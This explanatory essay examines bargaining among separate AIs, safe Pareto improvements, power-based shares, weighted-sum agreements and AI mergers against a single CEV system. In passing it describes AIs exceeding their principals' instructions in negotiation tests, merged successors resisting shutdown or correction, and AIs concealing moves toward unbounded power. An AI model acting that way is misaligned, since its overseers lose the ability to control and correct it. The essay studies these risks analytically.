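A surrogate goal may work only if an AI adopts it before making other commitments. Developers could accidentally prevent this if they forbade an AI to change its values without human approval and a crisis then made it impossible to reach anyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements. In its *Summer Update 2026*, it also reported that it had begun testing how willing models are to make commitments.

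Later research makes these improvements easier to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check by watching what happens, such as a promise not to use certain weapons, which could help AIs that can't inspect each other's code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the parties. In tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size tried, payments made safe improvements considerably more common.

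One of their examples, adapted here to Ana and Ben, shows that all the gains may go to one side. Each can dare or swerve:

| | Ana, Ben by default | Ana, Ben with the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Only Ana dares | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Only Ben dares | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

Ana and Ben agree in advance what each combination of choices will lead to, then write their choices on paper before acting. If only Ben writes "dare", Ana dares instead, which is worth 6 to her and 1 to him, and she pays him 4. She ends up with 2 instead of 1, and he gets the same 5 as before. No safe improvement of this kind can make Ben better off in this game. He loses nothing by agreeing, but he might refuse unless she shares her gain. She can't promise him a fixed payment without risking a loss, because she gains nothing when only she writes "dare".

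In other games, the sides may prefer different safe improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that payments tend to make it harder to agree on one. DiGiovanni and colleagues identify conditions under which AIs would each choose to take part and would agree on an improvement. Nobody would then do worse than if they had given in completely to the other side's demands. But the result requires each AI to verify how the others' commitments would have responded to different commitments, and to hold certain beliefs about how those who refuse to take part would bargain.

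### Shares that follow power

Safe Pareto improvements don't change who has the stronger bargaining position. CEV's fourth commitment is to give every living person equal standing, regardless of bargaining position. With separate AIs, equal standing can conflict with the sixth commitment, which is to give nobody a reason to fight.

The commenter on Arbital's page who argued that influence should be large enough to prevent defection also asked what a considerate person should do if made dictator of the world. That person could divide all resources equally or leave everything as it was, and people could fairly object to either choice. The commenter saw no simple principle for deciding which is right.

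Suppose Otto has the most powerful AI, Ana and Ben have weaker ones, and Mara has none. If they all cooperate, they have 100 units to divide. The first column shows what they would get without an agreement.

| | No agreement | Equal shares | Gains split four ways | Gains split without Mara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | 30 | 25 | 42 | 46 |
| Ana | 12 | 25 | 24 | 28 |
| Ben | 10 | 25 | 22 | 26 |
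| Mara | 0 | 25 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Otto would reject equal shares because he can get 30 by himself. In the third column, each person gets what they would have had without an agreement, plus a quarter of the gains from cooperating. Nobody then has a reason to withdraw, at least if each can only act alone.

A larger total could make equal shares acceptable. If there were 200 units and Otto could still get only 30 alone, he would accept an equal share of 50. But if the amount he could get alone also doubled, to 60, he would still refuse 50. The reader who commented on Arbital's page thought abundance could satisfy people who just want to live normal, happy lives. It would not satisfy everyone who cares how the world's resources are used, because those aims compete however much there is.

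Basing shares on power also encourages people to seek more power before they sign. If Otto builds a weapon that raises what he would get without an agreement from 30 to 34, his share in the third column rises from 42 to 45. He would give up as much as 3 units to have the weapon, even if he never used it. The rule therefore removes the motive to fight over a finished agreement but rewards an arms race beforehand. The parties could base shares on each person's power at an earlier date, but anyone who had gained power since then would have a reason to refuse.

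Equal shares are easier to accept when nobody knows who will be ahead. Suppose Otto, Ana and Ben each have the same chance of ending up in any of the three positions with an AI. Without an agreement, each can expect about 17 units, which is less than an equal share of 25. Even the current leader should agree, unless he expects to stay ahead or enjoys taking the risk. Equal treatment is therefore more likely in a field where the lead often changes than in one with a settled leader, provided the parties sign before the winner is clear.

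The table also assumes that Otto's AI does what he wants. If it exceeds his instructions, as some agents did in the negotiation tests, going it alone is worth less to him.

Uncertainty about who will lead does not help Mara if she has no chance of having a powerful AI. In the last column, the other three exclude her and each gain 4 units. This agreement passes the reader's test because nobody who could break it has a reason to object, and that would be true even if Mara stood for most of humanity.

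Mara might still receive something because others care about her. Ana could insist on a share for her, but would probably have to give something up in return. Arbital gives powerless people a vote partly because their relatives might otherwise take offence. When shares follow power, only those relatives with bargaining power can help them.

Mara's government may have an AI, but that AI's principal is the government, and her share would depend on how powerful her country is. A personal AI would not solve the problem either, because however well it argued for her, she would still have nothing if the talks failed. To protect her, the other three would have to agree that no settlement may leave anyone out, and each would get less as a result.

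## Does a binding agreement among AI systems recreate a single system?

Suppose the AIs acting for Otto, Ana and Ben reach a settlement that gives Mara a share, and they bind themselves to keep it. Their agreement may end the multipolar world they were negotiating in, because under Bostrom's definition a treaty can be a singleton, just as a machine can. The agreement could therefore bring back CEV's seventh commitment, which is to have one system with the power to carry out the result.

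The argument that it will return has three premises and a conclusion:

1. *Capable systems prefer efficient agreements.* If a change would help one party and hurt nobody, their AIs will find it and adopt it.
2. *Every efficient agreement maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities.*
3. *Systems that can verify and enforce such an agreement will act as one,* because they all pursue the same sum.
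4. *Many principals therefore end up with one aggregated extrapolation.* The utilities express their extrapolated volitions, and a single formula that combines them decides what happens.

### Why an efficient agreement maximises a weighted sum

The possible agreements can be plotted as points on a plane, as Roth did, with those further right better for Ana and those further up better for Ben. The points fill a convex shape, one with no dents, because lotteries between agreements are allowed. At an efficient agreement *P*, any change that helps Ana or Ben hurts the other.

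1. Points both above *P* and to its right would be better for both people, so no part of the shape lies there.
2. Those better points fill a quarter of the plane with its corner at *P*. The quarter has no dents either.
3. A straight line can always separate two convex areas that don't overlap. Here it must pass through *P*, which belongs to the shape and is also the corner of the quarter.
4. The line can't slope upwards to the right, because it would then cut into the quarter.
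5. The whole shape therefore lies on the line or on the side away from the quarter.

A line like this has the equation

*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ = *c*

where neither weight is negative. Every agreement on the line scores *c*, and every other agreement scores less, so none beats *P*. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove this for one machine that serves two principals, and the result extends to larger groups. They also state the reverse, that whatever maximises a weighted sum is efficient, but this is only certain if both weights are above zero. If Ben's weight is zero, the machine could waste things that he wants and that Ana doesn't care about.

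The theorem also covers rules that aren't defined in terms of a sum of utilities. When Ana and Ben could choose between plans worth (10, 7) and (0, 10), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution was a lottery between the two. That lottery maximises a sum in which Ben's utility counts 10/3 times as much as Ana's.

But so do both plans in the lottery, and every other lottery between them. The weights describe an agreement the parties have already reached, and may not be enough to identify it. In the 10-unit example, equal weights favour no division over another, so an AI following only the weights could give everything to Ana. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this as an unsolved problem, since Ben might then do worse than if he had refused to take part. It suggests changing the utilities very slightly so that the edge of the shape curves and each pair of weights picks out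 one point.

The proof requires lotteries. In Newberry and Ord's example of a compromise worth 5 to each side, one or the other of the two extreme options had a higher sum than the compromise at every exchange rate. If the parties refuse to gamble, that compromise is efficient, but no weights favour it. The theorem also doesn't apply to Otto, because he refuses to put a finite value on his shrine and so has no utility to add.

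### Do the principals want efficiency?

The first premise is plausible when the parties are dividing land or energy, at least if they avoid the disagreements over fairness that could lead to war. It is less plausible when they are bargaining over rights. The Prude or the Lewd might refuse to trade away his right to decide what he reads, and if his AI counts that refusal as part of what he wants, a looser arrangement may be efficient after all.

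CEV doesn't aim at efficiency either, since it can leave a dispute open even when a trade would help both sides. The single system this argument leads to would therefore do more than the one Yudkowsky proposed.

### When principals disagree about facts

The weights in the theorem apply to a whole plan, judged at the start using each person's own beliefs. If those beliefs differ, an AI that follows an efficient plan will seem to change its priorities as events unfold.

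In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. If their robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 27. If it instead looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights to their utilities, at least one of them can expect no more than 20, whatever the weights.

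An efficient plan has to multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that the person gave to what the AI then observed. Suppose Ana's and Ben's utilities start with equal weights. Ana's forecast gives rain a probability of 0.9, and Ben's gives it 0.3. If it rains, the weights become

0.5 × 0.9 : 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 : 0.15 = 3 : 1

The table shows how their joint AI would then divide 10 units. In the last column, each person's utility is the logarithm of the units they receive, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

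| Weather | Weights, Ana : Ben | Units if each is worth the same | Units if each extra one matters less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3 : 1 | 10, 0 | 7.5, 2.5 |
| Dry | 1 : 7 | 0, 10 | 1.25, 8.75 |

Under the plan in the third column, Ana expects 9 units and Ben expects 7, so both prefer it to getting 5 each. The plan is in effect a bet between them. After five rainy days with the same forecasts each day, the weights would be 243 to 1. A principal with inaccurate beliefs about the world could start with equal weight and soon have almost none.

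Evidence changes how much each person's goals count, using the same arithmetic as for updating a belief. Critch observes that the machine acts as though either Ana or Ben is right about both beliefs and values. His result assumes that each person knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Ben has seen a forecast that Ana hasn't, she might accept a lower weight in return for seeing it. People could also gain by misreporting their beliefs, as Ben did by misreporting how much he valued water.

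Extrapolation should remove some of these bets. CEV is based on what people would want if they *knew more*, and a single AI could give everyone its forecast. Ana and Ben would then agree about the rain, their weights would stay fixed, and Ben would not lose his share because of an error the AI could have corrected. CEV was meant to save Fred from a mistake about a box, so it would be odd to let Ana gain from Ben's similar mistake about the rain.

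Separate AIs have a harder time than a single AI removing factual disagreements among their principals. If each AI extrapolates its principal using its own forecast, a disagreement between the AIs replaces the one between the people. The AIs could share their evidence, but each would have to trust the other not to withhold any. Even with the same evidence, they might start from different assumptions about how the world works, and learning more doesn't determine what they should have assumed at the start. Shared evidence often makes such views converge eventually, but the AIs might have to set the weights in their agreement before then.

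### Building one successor

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge, and Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, applies the same choice to AIs. Trading partners have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but a merged company has to keep its managers and staff working in its interest. Two AIs could avoid that problem too by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utilities, then giving it all their information and property.

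Dai thought that jointly building a new AI would make verification much easier. Each AI would need to check the new one only while building it, and wouldn't have to prove what code the other was already running. The parties could build it where both can watch and hand over their property in small steps, so that neither is ever at the other's mercy. He suggested that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton. Minds that can't merge could rewrite their own goals to match, with a trusted third party checking them, but the process might stop at two blocs because no third party would be left.

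Dai assumed that the merged AI would average the parties' beliefs as well as their utilities. Critch later showed that averaging beliefs can be inefficient, because it rules out bets that both parties want.

LessWrong's *value handshakes* describes a merger in which each AI's influence depends on its strength. In an example from the writer Scott Alexander, a human-built AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and an alien AI wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they rewrite themselves as one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This avoids the destruction of a war. It also has advantages over splitting the universe, because the merged AI can use each resource for whichever product it suits better and can face any third party united.

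A weighted sum may not produce that mix. Suppose there are 100 units of matter, and each makes one paperclip or one thumbtack. An AI that maximises

0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks

makes 100 paperclips and no thumbtacks, because every unit scores higher as a paperclip. The thumbtack AI would have done better to fight. The two AIs could instead maximise paperclips^0.6 × thumbtacks^0.4, a weighted form of Nash's product, which is largest at 60 and 40. The weights in a sum are exchange rates between utilities, so an AI with 40% of the weight may get nothing.

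All this depends on being able to verify the successor. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a sceptical forum post, argues that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to merge. It compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. Dai's shortcut helps less if the successor is a neural network. Ana's and Ben's AIs could watch every step of its training and still not know whether it would pursue the agreed goal, which is the problem their own developers faced.

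Merging may also conflict with human control. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post by Dai, argues that an AI that lets a person shut it down or change it seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't. If Ana could switch off the joint successor, Ben's AI would hand its property to something she controlled. If merging gives AIs a large advantage, principals who insist on keeping control could fall behind those who don't.

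The post also infers from the same idea that robots that had merged would need no laws among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that such laws would also protect people, who could then live comfortably off their property among far more capable robots.

Systems can pursue one goal without building a joint machine. Oesterheld argues that civilisations too far apart to interact would gain most if each maximised the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Nobody enforces this arrangement, so only those who treat their own choice as evidence of what others will do would join it, as with the unenforced funding of consensium. The third premise is therefore true of systems that can build and verify a faithful successor, but no one has shown that AIs can do this.

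### Can several systems last?

AIs that can't merge might coexist, or competition might leave only one kind. In a published conversation, Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, disagrees about which is more likely with plex, a pseudonymous participant who has worked in AI safety for about a decade.

Plex argues from *convergent consequentialism*, the idea that capable agents tend to become ones that steer the world towards particular outcomes. An agent that sees further ahead can steer towards situations in which it has still more influence. In a world of human-level and far more capable agents, people would soon lose their influence unless strong principles protected them. AIs that devoted fewer resources to looking after people would outcompete those that devoted more. If a rule required every AI to support 100,000 people, competition would favour the AIs that used the fewest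 resources to comply.

Tang's alternative is *symbiogenesis*, in which larger agents absorb smaller ones as parts, the way early cells absorbed the ancestors of mitochondria. The result can look like one agent from outside and many from inside. Tang would start by aligning today's systems, use them to help communities coordinate, and then build local stewards that each care for one community. Conflicts would go to the next level up, but never to the top. Tang prefers this approach to extrapolation and takes the idea of *coherent blended volition* from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who proposed that people learn to combine what they want over time.

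Plex doubts that a powerful steward would stay within its limits, since greater influence helps with almost any task and unbounded systems would earn more. Tang answers with the example of Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Governments committed to phasing it out before the alternatives were commercially viable, and the deadline pushed companies to develop them. Plex replies that nobody has held back a technology as valuable as AI, and that hiding a move towards unbounded systems is much easier than detecting it.

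Tang and plex use different labels, but both want a stable system at the top that prevents disasters and leaves freedom below it. Tang accepts that a community that cares for people will lose to a rival that spends everything on growth, unless someone can punish the rival. Plex sees this kind of stable system in the Culture, a fictional society run by many superintelligent Minds. If one Mind did something repulsive, the others would unite to stop it, so plex counts the whole society as a kind of singleton.

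Plex's argument shows that lasting plurality needs some shared enforcement, but enforcing a few rules doesn't require merging every goal. Ana's and Ben's AIs could both punish anyone who attacked people while still disagreeing about the valley. Whether such a narrow agreement could last without gradually weakening is uncertain. If plex is right that cheating is easy to hide, the enforcers would need wide powers of inspection, which would make their agreement much broader.

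Biology offers some evidence that competition doesn't always leave one winner. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, points out that plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean and yet remain diverse. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. Among agents that can plan, he expects coalitions to keep any one agent from dominating, because an agent stronger than each of its rivals may still be weaker than all of them together.

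Millidge thinks cooperation needs roughly equal power, repeated dealings and gains from trade. He admits that merging could undo these conditions, and that the chance of a singleton should rise over time because a world that has one doesn't go back to having several systems. Distance might limit a singleton's size. A signal would take minutes to cross a mind that filled a sphere around the sun, and the mind's agents at another star would have to act for years without instructions and might develop different goals.

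This is good evidence that many kinds of agent can survive competition, but weaker evidence that people will, since the ocean's diversity doesn't protect any particular species. One reader of the talk notes that companies also keep reputations and honour agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead.

### The same behaviour on different terms

Even if a treaty between separate AIs, a jointly built successor and an AI running CEV would all produce the same world today, their principals would still be in different positions.

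| | One AI running CEV | A joint successor | A treaty between separate AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the weights | Equal standing for all living people | Bargaining power at the time of the merger | Bargaining power at signing, and at any later renegotiation |
| Who consented | Nobody directly; the AI predicts what people would want | The parties with AIs | The parties with AIs |
| Who can leave | Nobody, unless extrapolated humanity would allow it | Nobody, once the property has changed hands | Any party that will bear the penalty |
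| Who can amend | Extrapolated humanity | Nobody, unless the parties built in a procedure | The parties, under the rules they signed |

The first row matters for Mara even if her share is the same in every column. Under CEV she has her share because she is alive, while under the other two she has it because somebody with an AI insisted, and she could have lost it if that person had bargained differently. The second row is also less reassuring than it looks, because the AIs may have consented for their principals, who may not know what they gave up.

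The right to leave conflicts with efficiency. After the rain, Ben has a quarter of the weight and would like to withdraw. If he were free to do so, Ana would have had no reason to accept the bet, because Ben could keep his winnings if it stayed dry and avoid his losses if it rained. Allowing free exit therefore rules out bets like this and any other gain that depends on a party keeping its word after things go badly.

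A joint successor also resists correction. If it maximises a fixed sum, it will judge any proposed change to that sum by the current sum, and most changes will score badly. CEV is meant to begin with a step that can rewrite itself. To preserve this, the parties would have to include their right to amend the successor's goal in the goal itself, and Ana's AI would have to accept that a later amendment might undo what it had negotiated for her.

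### Are several flawed systems safer than one?

So far, we have assumed that each AI knows its principal's volition exactly. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are *fragile*, meaning that an AI whose values are only slightly wrong could create a future containing almost nothing people care about. Having several AIs might reduce this danger if they have different faults.

Suppose people care about ten things, and training leaves one of them, chosen at random, out of each AI's values. A single AI in charge will neglect one of the ten. If three such AIs share control and their omissions are independent, the chance that they all neglect the same thing is one in a hundred. But AIs built with similar data and methods will probably share their faults, like Dale and Saad's three copies of one model. Sharing control also doesn't help if every AI wants something worthless to people. The paperclip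 and thumbtack AIs can reach a settlement that is fair to both of them and leaves nothing for Ana.

Millidge hopes that people will align their AIs with different but overlapping values, and that whatever values all the AIs share will be good enough. This resembles CEV's rule of acting only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, and it gives some protection as long as each AI can refuse what the others propose. Merging the AIs into one that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities removes that protection. With equal weights, the joint AI would carry out a plan worth 10 to each of two members and −15 to the third, because the total is 5. The third member may have accepted that risk in return for gains elsewhere. But if it was the only member that still cared about the people the plan would hurt, no independent AI would remain to object on their behalf.
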